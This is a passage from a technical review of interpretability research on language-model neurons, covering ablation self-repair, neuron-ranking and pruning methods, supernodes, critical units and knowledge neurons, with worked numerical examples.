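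Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had found such repair after removing whole layers. Their model had been trained without dropout, which forces a network to cope with missing parts during training, so dropout could not explain the repair they saw. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. For many heads in later layers, the model partly made up for the loss, but the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the layers after the removed head overcompensated, and the correct token became more likely than it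 had been with the head in place.

Part of this repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, the logit changes by

(r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.3 and r is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.300 − 0.306 = −0.006. The head appears to do almost nothing, even though no later component has compensated for its removal. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, r was above 1 on every token with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resampling. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of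 a head's direct effect on average. Holding the divisor fixed during the ablation prevents this, but it would also hide the effect of an entropy neuron.

Neurons contribute to the repair by no longer counteracting the removed component. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible usually vary from token to token. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

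Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons don't switch on in response to damage. They changed the dose of the neurons that carry the true/false verdict and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

If b is 0.5 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.5 at a dose of −1. The unit opposes the verdict neurons at the same rate throughout, but a researcher who sees only the first and last values might conclude that a backup has become active. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the verdict neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, negative in 52 and positive in 16. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

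This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. But the units came from a list chosen for truth-related vocabulary, the task had only one kind of answer, and the researchers say true switching could still occur elsewhere. With or without such a switch, a single ablation can underestimate a neuron's importance.

A remedy is to ablate twice. Gong and colleagues first remove the components they already know, then measure how much each remaining component's effect grows:

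growth = effect of removing B after A − effect of removing B alone

If either A or B alone can supply a contribution of 3, removing B alone has an effect of 0 and removing it after A has an effect of 3. B's score is the growth in its effect, which is 3. An irrelevant neuron scores 0. In a test with eight known backup heads, this method ranked a backup head above another head in 94% of comparisons, compared with 60% for ranking by a single ablation and 50% expected from guessing.

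The method has to start from a known component. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of MLP neurons, far too many to test. Starting from one suspected neuron or group leaves about 459,000 candidates. A score that takes less compute than testing can then narrow these down.

### Testing a vocabulary reading

Ahmad and colleagues' study also shows that a neuron's token list is weak evidence of what the neuron does. Every neuron they examined had words for truth or falsity near the top or bottom of its list, but only one or two per model accounted for the verdict. Many of the others had no effect or made the right answer less likely. One neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", but on average it pushed the model slightly away from the correct verdict.

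A reading of the writing vector predicts how a neuron changes the logits. If a researcher sets the neuron to zero, the logit of token t should change directly by

−a × (u_t · w_out) / S

Here a is the activation, S is the final divisor, and w_out includes the normalization's learned gains. Gemma 2 also normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so w_out must also include that step's gains, and the calculation must include its divisor.

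If the researcher holds S and all later blocks fixed, the measured change has to match the formula, because both are the same calculation. A mismatch means there is an error in the code or the formula. Testing the claim itself requires letting the later blocks respond to the change. Suppose the formula predicts that "red" will fall by 1 and "seven" will rise by 1.5. Measured changes of −0.9 and 1.3 would support the reading, whereas changes of −0.1 and 0.1 would mean that later layers undo most of the neuron's direct effect. The test should also cover texts on which the activation is negative.

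Researchers can use a neuron's input weights to list the tokens that should activate it. To test the list, they can place those tokens in varied sentences and compare the neuron's activations with those for unlisted tokens of similar frequency. WeightLens runs a simpler version of this test, using one token at a time. Researchers also need to collect the tokens that activate the neuron most in ordinary text and check how many are on the list, because a neuron that fires on "plots" as predicted may fire far more often on code tokens that aren't on the list.

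### Testing an activation-based ranking

A ranking of neurons always partly fits the texts used to produce it, so researchers should choose the neurons on one set of texts and ablate them on another, preferably one that includes a different kind of text. For example, if the top 50 neurons for arithmetic were chosen using sums written in digits, ablating them should also make the model worse at sums written in words, unless the claim is only about digits.

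The damage also needs a matched control. Suppose ablating the 50 chosen neurons raises the loss on arithmetic by 0.20, and ablating 50 random neurons raises it by 0.01. The difference looks convincing, but the chosen neurons may simply write longer vectors, so that removing them disturbs the stream more. If 50 neurons from the same layers with similar values of activation × writing length raise the loss by 0.17, most of the effect has nothing to do with the ranking. A fair comparison uses many such sets. If k of n control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the probability of a result this strong by chance is about

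p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 100 control sets, none of which does as much damage, p is about 0.01. With 16 sets it can't fall below 0.06.

Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for their backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, how much they hurt task performance and how much they changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the known backups ranked above other heads in only 40% of comparisons. The method therefore depends on which heads are missing as well as how badly the model is damaged.

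Researchers can use a control matched for damage to show that intervening on the chosen neurons causes a different kind of damage, as in Kong and colleagues' comparison of grammar with other abilities, but not that it causes more damage. To show that a ranking picks neurons that are more important than randomly chosen ones, they have to match the size of the intervention and let the damage vary.

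### Testing a positional claim

Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 is very active on the first token of texts that begin with "The". It could be responding to the position, to the word, or to the two together. To tell these apart, a researcher can ablate the neuron at one position at a time, move "The" to a later position, and put other tokens first. The following invented numbers are the average increase in loss over the next 50 tokens:

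| | Neuron ablated at first position | Neuron ablated at 20th position |
|---|---|---|
| "The" is at that position | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Another token is at that position | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Changing the position makes an average difference of 0.39 − 0.025 = 0.365, while changing the token makes a difference of only 0.215 − 0.20 = 0.015. The difference between positions is also nearly the same for "The" (0.37) as for other tokens (0.36). This pattern supports a positional role. Other results would support different conclusions:

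| "The", first | "The", 20th | Other, first | Other, 20th | What the neuron's role depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.02 | Position |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Token |
| 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | This token at this position |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Neither |

Only the third column distinguishes a positional neuron from one that also requires the first word to be "The". If every text begins with the same word or marker, the researcher has no data for that column, however many texts there are.

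The same table is useful for activations, but activations show only where the neuron fires, not whether it affects the output there. Matched controls are important here too, because many attention heads attend to the first token, and disturbing almost any large activation there might impair the model. The controls should be neurons from the same layer with similar first-token activations, ablated at the same position.

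The researcher also has to let the later attention blocks respond, because the neuron can affect predictions at later positions only through them.

The replacement value must be chosen carefully. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 60 at the first position and 0.1 everywhere else. Replacing 60 with the neuron's average at the first position leaves the positional signal intact and removes only small differences between texts. Replacing it with 0.1, the average at other positions, removes the signal. Following the usual advice to keep the replacement close to normal values would therefore hide the effect the researcher wants to measure. But 0.1 is unusual at the first position, so some of the damage may come from spoofing, and the researcher needs the matched controls to measure how much.

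Moving a token changes both its position and how much text comes before it. In GPT-2, researchers can separate position from context by swapping two position vectors while leaving the words in order. Ran-Milo and colleagues did this for a whole MLP block, and the same swap would work for testing one neuron.

Models with rotary encoding have no position vectors to swap, so the researcher can instead place varying amounts of text before the token and see when the effect disappears. If the model's input normally starts with a beginning-of-text marker, the test should also include texts with the marker removed or moved, because the attention sink in Llama and Mistral moves with the marker.

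## Which methods pick the right neurons when compared directly?

Researchers compare methods directly by removing the neurons that each method ranks lowest or highest and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Methods that estimate a neuron's effect on the loss usually do best, while ranking neurons by the size of their weights does little better than choosing at random. Most of these comparisons measure general importance, so a method that does well in them won't necessarily find the neurons behind a particular behaviour.

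### Seven selectors on five models

Eswar and colleagues compared seven selectors on five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The selectors rank individual rows of the weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million such rows. They pooled all the rows of a model into one ranking, set the lowest-ranked share to zero, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining. They then repeated the test with the highest-ranked share. A good selector gives low perplexity in the first test, because the rows it ranks lowest are safe to remove, and high perplexity in the second.

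Two of the selectors, relevance propagation and integrated gradients, estimate how much each row contributes to the model's loss, and a third, the consensus, averages their rankings. Mean activation scores each row by the average size of its output, and weight magnitude scores it by the average size of its weights. Wanda, which was designed for pruning single weights, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. For this comparison, the researchers summed these products over each row. The seventh selector gives the rows random scores.

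Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of rows removed. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6:

| Selector | Lowest-ranked rows removed | Highest-ranked rows removed | Gap in perplexity | Gap in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
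| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |
| Weight magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 0.7 |

A model that gives every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity of 128,256. Removing the supposedly unimportant rows therefore made the model worse than uniform guessing for each of the four selectors that don't estimate effects on the loss. Selecting by weight magnitude gave the highest perplexity, higher than selecting at random.

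Even the best selectors did a lot of damage. With the consensus, average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67% to 39%. Relevance propagation gave a perplexity about 900 times lower than random selection did, but its accuracy was slightly worse, at 29% compared with 32%. Perplexity can therefore differ greatly between models that all fail at the same tasks.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the model and on how many rows the researchers remove. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest Wanda or mean-activation scores left perplexity at its original 19.0, while using any of the three attribution methods to choose the rows raised it to between 36 and 57. At 20%, the attribution methods again did much better.

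### Why a large gap can flatter a poor selector

Eswar and colleagues summarize each selector by its gap:

gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

Weight magnitude has a larger gap than Wanda and mean activation, even though its lowest-ranked rows were the most harmful to remove. Both removals destroyed the model, so the gap is just the difference between two enormous perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it magnifies differences between broken models. Raising the loss from 13.9 to 14.5 adds about 900,000 to perplexity, while raising it from 2.4 to 4.2 adds only 56, though the second change does far more harm to a working model.

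Random scores should have a gap near zero, so their gap gives an idea of the noise. In Gemma 3 12B, it was about −3 billion. Wanda's gap in that model was 1.65 billion and relevance propagation's was 2.4 million, so Wanda looks almost 700 times better by this measure. But removing Wanda's lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to 907,000, compared with 514 for relevance propagation.

The difference in average loss, shown in the last column of the table, avoids most of this distortion. By this measure, weight magnitude is just above random selection, and the three attribution methods are far ahead of everything else. The damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows still needs reporting separately, because a method could get a large difference by ranking a few essential rows at the top while ordering all the others badly.

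### Stable rankings are not necessarily valid

A cheap way to check a selector is to compute its ranking on different amounts of text and see whether the ranking changes. Eswar and colleagues did this with 8 and 128 samples of at most 128 tokens each. They measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. They also measured the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of removed rows, which is the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

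| Selector | Rank correlation | Overlap of removed rows | Perplexity, 8 samples | Perplexity, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 98% | 196,927 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 93% | 190,640 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 76% | 123 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 73% | 79 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 64% | 1,092 | 830 |

The two most stable selectors, weight magnitude and Wanda, were by far the worst. A score can be stable without measuring importance. Ranking rows by the order in which they are stored, for example, would be perfectly stable. Weight magnitude is perfectly stable because it doesn't use text. Wanda uses text only to estimate the typical size of each input, and a thousand tokens are enough for that. More text made the estimate more precise, but removing the rows Wanda selected then did more harm.

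An unstable ranking isn't a good sign either. Among the attribution methods, relevance propagation was the least stable and had the highest perplexity. Its scores depend on gradient-like coefficients that vary between texts, so eight samples are too few to settle the order of rows with similar scores.

### Choosing the layer or choosing the row

Ranking all rows in a model together determines both how many are removed from each layer and which ones. Eswar and colleagues separated these two effects by removing as many rows from each layer as an attribution method did, but choosing them at random within the layer. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, compared with 762,286 when rows were chosen at random from the whole model. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from how many rows were removed from each layer. Using integrated gradients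 to choose the specific rows as well lowered perplexity to 97.8.

The rows selected by relevance propagation gave a perplexity of 830, which is worse than the 459 for random rows from the same layers. The bottom of its ranking evidently came from suitable layers but included some rows that are important to the model. In another control, the researchers averaged its ranking with a shuffled version of the integrated gradients ranking. This lowered perplexity to 119, so adding noise improved the ranking. Averaging the two unshuffled rankings lowered perplexity to 66, which shows that agreement between the methods also helps.

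Using a single ranking for the whole model may explain why mean activation did so badly. Outputs can be much larger in one matrix than in another for reasons unrelated to importance, so a single ranking could remove too many rows from the matrices with small outputs. Attribution scores are less affected because they all estimate effects on the same loss. Removing equal numbers of rows from each matrix would show how much of the difference between the two methods remains.

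### A few neurons account for most of the loss

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, ranked only MLP neurons, which they call channels. They score neuron i by a loss proxy:

LP_i = ½ × average over tokens of (a_i g_i)²

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation a_i. The formula comes from a standard approximation of how much the loss would rise if the activation were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass per text are enough to score all neurons. The whole run took about 15 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 GPU.

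The product inside the square makes the proxy different from a combination of averages. Take three invented neurons and a text of two tokens:

| Neuron | Activations | Gradients | Average squared activation | Average activation × gradient | Loss proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 10, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

P and Q have the same average squared activation and the same average squared gradient, but Q is active only where the loss doesn't depend on it. R has the smallest activations but the highest proxy. Its effects on the two tokens cancel out in the average of activation × gradient, but the proxy squares each effect before averaging, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a neuron even if the neuron helps on some tokens and does equal harm on others.

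In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer held a median of 58.7% of the layer's total proxy, with individual layers ranging from 33.0% to 86.1%. Cherilyn and Safaai call these neurons, of which there are 143 per layer, supernodes. The highest score in a layer was typically about 2,600 times the average. During the training of OLMo-2 7B, the top 1%'s share grew from 18.6% after about a billion tokens to 71.7% at the end.

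Simpler statistics would not have found the same neurons. The proxy's rank correlation was −0.003 with the length of the writing vector and 0.32 with the average squared activation. The top 1% by activation and the top 1% by proxy shared around 15 of 143 neurons per layer (a Jaccard overlap of about 5%), while two random sets of that size would share one or two.

Which neurons are supernodes depends heavily on the calibration data, the text used for scoring. Cherilyn and Safaai computed the proxy on Wikipedia articles, general web text, code and scientific papers, and the top sets from different kinds of text overlapped by only about 6% on average. Sets chosen by activation overlapped 3.7 times as much. Anyone who calls a particular neuron a supernode therefore needs to specify the calibration data. The concentration itself, however, appeared in every domain.

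### Do supernodes explain the damage from pruning?

Cherilyn and Safaai tested the proxy by removing half or more of a model's MLP neurons at once, again without retraining. Their basic method removes the neurons with the lowest proxy and excludes supernodes from removal. They adapted methods designed for single weights by adding up the scores of all weights belonging to a neuron:

| Method | Perplexity, 8B, half removed | Supernodes removed, 8B | Perplexity, 70B, half removed | Perplexity, 70B, 70% removed |
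|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 6.2 | 0% | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Loss proxy | 55.8 | 0% | 10.71 | 36.29 |
| Activation size | 65.5 | 19.6% | 26.84 | 420.51 |
| Wanda | 989 | 24.3% | 15.43 | 349 |
| SparseGPT | 5,256 | 34.6% | 224 | 24,717 |
| Weight magnitude | 9,790 | 41.7% | 123 | 14,061 |

The loss proxy did best in both Llama 3.1 models, and weight magnitude did badly, as in the comparison of matrix rows. In the 8B model, random selection gave a perplexity of 17,429, less than twice the perplexity that weight magnitude gave. Activation size came close to the loss proxy in that model, which supports the idea that ranking different kinds of matrices together had put activation size at a disadvantage.

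The results for Wanda and SparseGPT apply only to removing whole neurons. When Cherilyn and Safaai used these methods as intended and removed half of the individual MLP weights, perplexity in the 8B model rose only to 9.3 with Wanda and 8.9 with SparseGPT.

A pruning run that removed supernodes first, again taking out half of all neurons, raised perplexity to about 812,000. This doesn't show that losing some supernodes explains the other methods' failures, because methods that removed similar numbers of them had very different perplexities. Pruning by activation size removed 897 of the 4,576 supernodes and gave a perplexity of 65.5. SlimLLM, another pruning method, removed 1,005 and reached 178, while OWL removed 1,009 and reached 585. Either some supernodes matter much more than others, or the outcome depends on what else the method removes.

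Explicitly protecting the supernodes made almost no difference when half the neurons were removed. When Cherilyn and Safaai protected randomly chosen neurons instead and pruned the rest by loss proxy, perplexity was 55.9, compared with 55.8 when they protected the supernodes. The proxy already ranks supernodes far above the neurons it would remove, so they survive without special protection. The good result supports the ranking as a whole, but doesn't show that the top 1% is a natural group.

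They recommend computing the proxy on text similar to what the model will later process, because the supernodes differ so much between domains. Their own test did not support this. With 128 sequences for scoring, a version of the method reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 48.4 on Wikipedia text when the scoring text came from Wikipedia and 40.3 when it came from general web pages. A pruning method only needs to avoid removing too many useful neurons, and two rankings can both do that even if they disagree about the top 1%.

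### How a handful of units can break a model

The pruning comparisons mostly test the bottom of a ranking. Two other studies tested the very top. Qin and colleagues, who found that disabling a few units can wreck a model, located these units by their sensitivity to noise:

1. Add random noise to the token embeddings of a short text and record how much each unit's activation changes.
2. Repeat this 100 times and rank the units by their average change.
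3. Disable the top unit, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 units. The severity varied widely. Three units in Gemma 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹, while three in Qwen2.5 72B raised it from 10.23 to 22,400. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude in a 72-billion-parameter model, but its results table shows that increase in Gemma 7B.

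To check whether every unit in a set is necessary, Qin and colleagues disabled all possible subsets of the four critical units in two small models:

| Units disabled | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

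The researchers found these sets using the noise ranking, although it contains no information about the model's output. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, they also disabled up to 1,000 units chosen at random, by activation size or by gradient size. Disabling these units never did comparable damage.

The critical units are mostly outputs of W_out in the first and last layers, which is also where Llama models create and cancel massive activations. Disabling the units could therefore cause damage by removing these activations. Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not just outliers in scale, because the results were almost identical when they ran the models at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not the effect of massive activations, which are equally large at every precision. Replacing each unit's activation with its average at the same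 position would be a better test, since this leaves massive activations almost unchanged.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, did succeed in using activation size to find important neurons, which they call "keystone neurons". These can be rows or columns of any attention or MLP matrix. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and averaged the size of each unit's activation over the generated answer. Within each matrix, they kept the units that ranked near the top on all four prompts. They then disabled a growing number of these units and measured performance.

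When Ji and colleagues disabled 90 units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks. Disabling 90 random units lowered the score on the MMLU exam only from 71.3% to 70.6%. They compared activation sizes within each matrix, whereas a single ranking across all matrices can consist mostly of units from a few matrices with large outputs. This might explain why activation size worked in their study but not in Qin and colleagues' study, though the two studies also used different models.

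In further controls, Ji and colleagues disabled the same number of random units from a single type of matrix, which had little effect. Disabling units with large weight norms or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse either. When they repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, they found mostly the same units, with an average overlap of 74% to 97% depending on the model. This stability is reassuring because the ablations support the ranking here, but the prompts in every group came from the same four benchmarks and shared their format.

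Their results for Qwen3 8B depend heavily on how damage is measured. Disabling 126 units reduced all four accuracies to zero but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 15.69 to 23.74. The zero on MMLU is suspicious, because guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form, which would produce a zero even if it still had some of the knowledge. Disabling 126 random units also lowered its mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%, so random sets are not always harmless.

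In another test, Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with their averages over a generated answer, or with their values at the first generated token. Accuracy was still zero. They conclude that the model needs the exact value at each token, not just a constant of the right size. But both replacements come from the answer. If they were also applied to the prompt, they would have erased any value that occurs only at the prompt's first token, and a unit that matters only there could have caused the collapse.

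### The best case for weight-only measures

Weight magnitude does poorly in both pruning comparisons. It also does poorly in image classifiers. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* that the largest 10% of individual weights include at most about 25% of the most important 10%. But researchers can measure other things besides weight size without running the model.

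Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, used entropy to measure how evenly a neuron's writing weights are spread over the residual stream. The entropy is low if a few weights are much larger than the others and high if all are similar. This measure is unrelated to entropy neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same total weight of 4, but one writes (4, 0, 0, 0) and the other (1, 1, 1, 1). If we treat each weight's share of the total as a probability, the first neuron has an entropy of 0 and the second an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

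Neurons with uneven writing weights were more important for performance. Stahlberg and Kumar used this finding to build a pruning method that needs no data and works considerably better than removing neurons at random or by magnitude. They also fine-tuned PaLM-2 and Gemma-2 models with an extra loss term that makes the weights less even. This gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, programming and language understanding.

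This makes sense because the neurons that produce massive activations in Llama models have unusually large writing weights for a few coordinates. Selecting for low entropy would help find such neurons, but it could miss neurons that write small amounts to many coordinates, as a neuron that favours a particular token may well do.

The result shows that weights contain information about importance beyond their magnitude, but not that they contain as much as activations and gradients do, because random selection and weight magnitude are weak baselines. Testing the entropy score against the loss proxy on the same model, with equal numbers of neurons removed from each layer, would answer that question.

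Weights can also extend a ranking that started from data. Cherilyn and Safaai took the supernodes of one layer and identified the 256 coordinates of the residual stream to which these neurons write most strongly. They then searched the next layer for neurons whose reading weights are concentrated on the same coordinates. When they set these coordinates to zero at the input to that layer, the activations of the neurons they had found changed 1.94 times as much as those of random neurons. When they removed 70% of all neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, protecting a tenth of this group lowered perplexity from 629 to 423. Protection made almost no difference when they removed half.

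### From general importance to function and position

Pruning tests show which neurons a model can lose while still predicting ordinary text. For making a model smaller, the loss proxy and integrated gradients are the best-supported ways to choose those neurons. But pruning tests don't show what a neuron does. For example, a pruning method could easily remove the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a neuron the model can't lose could be needed for grammar, attention sinks or almost anything else.

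Eswar and colleagues therefore added a second test of whether a selector could find rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. For each prompt in matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they computed the difference between the logits of words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and those that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure". They then used attribution to identify rows that push the model towards a helpful answer more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The final score subtracts a penalty for rows that are important for ordinary text.

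In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removing the rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The intact model refused 49% of requests about hate, and removing the rows chosen by mean activation lowered this to 12%. Mean activation scores have no sign, so they cannot separate rows that favour a refusal from rows that favour a helpful answer.

The test included a control for layers. The researchers compared the rows chosen by relevance propagation with random rows, removing the same number from each layer:

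| Type of request | Refusals, chosen rows removed | Refusals, random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Relevance propagation had lost to random selection from the same layers at finding dispensable rows, but here it won by a wide margin. A method's pruning results are therefore a poor guide to how well it finds the components that affect a behaviour. About 78% of the rows in relevance propagation's top 1% belonged to W_gate or W_in. Removing such a row disables one MLP neuron, so the finding is largely about neurons in the usual sense.

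The edit was imprecise. For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to remove 5% to 10% of all rows, and at the upper end of that range the models could no longer solve simple mathematics problems. The edited models also refused 57% to 88% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 30% before.

The methods also disagreed on which rows to remove. Removing the rows chosen by either relevance propagation or integrated gradients increased refusals, but the two methods' top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but neither method was consistently better on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. Many different sets of rows can produce the same change in behaviour, so success in this test shows that removing a set is enough to cause the change, but not that the model normally relies on that set to decide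 whether to refuse.

Position is harder to study with these scores because averaging over tokens can hide a neuron that matters at only one position. Eswar and colleagues computed their general attribution scores on calibration texts of at most 128 tokens, so a neuron that acts only after the 200th token could not score high, even if it is important in longer texts. The loss proxy is easier to adapt to study position because its forward and backward passes already give the activation and gradient at every token, which researchers could average separately for each position.

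## Do neurons named for a function really carry it?

Researchers have named neurons after facts, relations and hallucinations, often because removing the neurons harms the matching behaviour, but that harm alone doesn't justify the name. If a model can no longer name the capital of Ireland without a certain neuron, the neuron might hold that fact, but it might also promote the word "Dublin" in any sentence or support the model's answers in general. To tell these roles apart, researchers have to test the neuron on inputs where each role would have a different effect.

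### Knowledge neurons

The best-known example comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT base, an older model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 MLP neurons. For each of 27,738 facts, they wrote several prompts with different wording, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and searched for neurons as follows:

1. Use integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of the right answer, with a baseline of zero.
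2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that most of the fact's prompts have in common.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to one particular wording. The method found about four neurons per fact because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold in step 3 until the average was between two and five.

They then set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen by activation alone:

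| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of right answer, activations at zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in probability of right answer, activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

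The changes are relative, so a probability of 40% would fall to about 28%. The neurons influence the answer, but most of its probability remains without them. The baseline is also weak, since the most active neurons are often active on all kinds of input.

Dai and colleagues also measured the knowledge neurons' activation on texts from the web. The average was 0.485 in texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 in texts that contained only the subject, with a random word hidden. However, a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would also pass this test, because "Dublin" was the hidden word only in the first kind of text. Step 3 can't remove such a neuron, because all prompts for a fact have the same answer.

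Four prompts would be enough to separate the main possibilities. In this table, "yes" means that the neuron should contribute to the answer:

| What the neuron is for | Capital of Ireland | Birthplace of James Joyce | Capital of France | Currency of Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| The answer "Dublin" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The relation "capital of" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
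| The subject "Ireland" | Yes | No | No | Yes |

One of Dai and colleagues' examples suggests that the neurons identified for a fact can be tied to more than a single word. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence stating that fact, but only 1.27 on one calling the city an iconic destination, even though "Dublin" was the hidden word in both. However, the word is easier to guess in the first sentence, so the activation may reflect the probability the model assigns to it.

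### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Dai and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of the neurons they had identified. In 2023, Hase and colleagues cast doubt on whether a successful edit shows that a fact was stored where the edit was made. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and then edited MLP layers to replace the facts. Edits also worked in layers that tracing had not picked out, and the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

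That study looked at whole layers and located facts by a different method, so it doesn't contradict the effect of suppressing the neurons Dai and colleagues identified. But it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, because an edit can add something that overrides the old fact wherever it is.

Niu and colleagues raised a broader objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They found that the same editing methods could change how a model handles certain grammatical patterns, and concluded that MLP weights store complex patterns that affect which words the model produces but don't amount to knowledge.

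One could reply that a fact in a language model may never be more than such a pattern. The dispute would then be partly about the word "knowledge", but part of it can still be tested by suppressing the neurons and having the model complete "Dublin is the capital of ___". The correct answer should become less likely if the neurons hold the fact about Dublin, and should be unaffected if they only make "Dublin" more likely after certain words.

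Another reply is that models store facts redundantly. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, in which several neurons carry the same fact and the others can supply it when one is missing. Redundancy could explain why suppressing four neurons leaves about 70% of the probability. Ablating the suspected substitutes as well would test this explanation.

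### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Many studies find neurons with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. In 2022, Antverg and Belinkov pointed out two problems. First, researchers often use the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, so a good classifier can make a poor ranking look good. Second, a probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use.

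In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained probes to tell whether a word in Python code was playing its grammatical role ("for" at the start of a loop) or merely appearing somewhere, such as in a comment. On the MLP neurons of a model with random weights, the median accuracy was 80%, where guessing would give 50%. This model had learned nothing, so its neurons supported no ability, but the probes could still succeed because even random weights pass on some information about the input.

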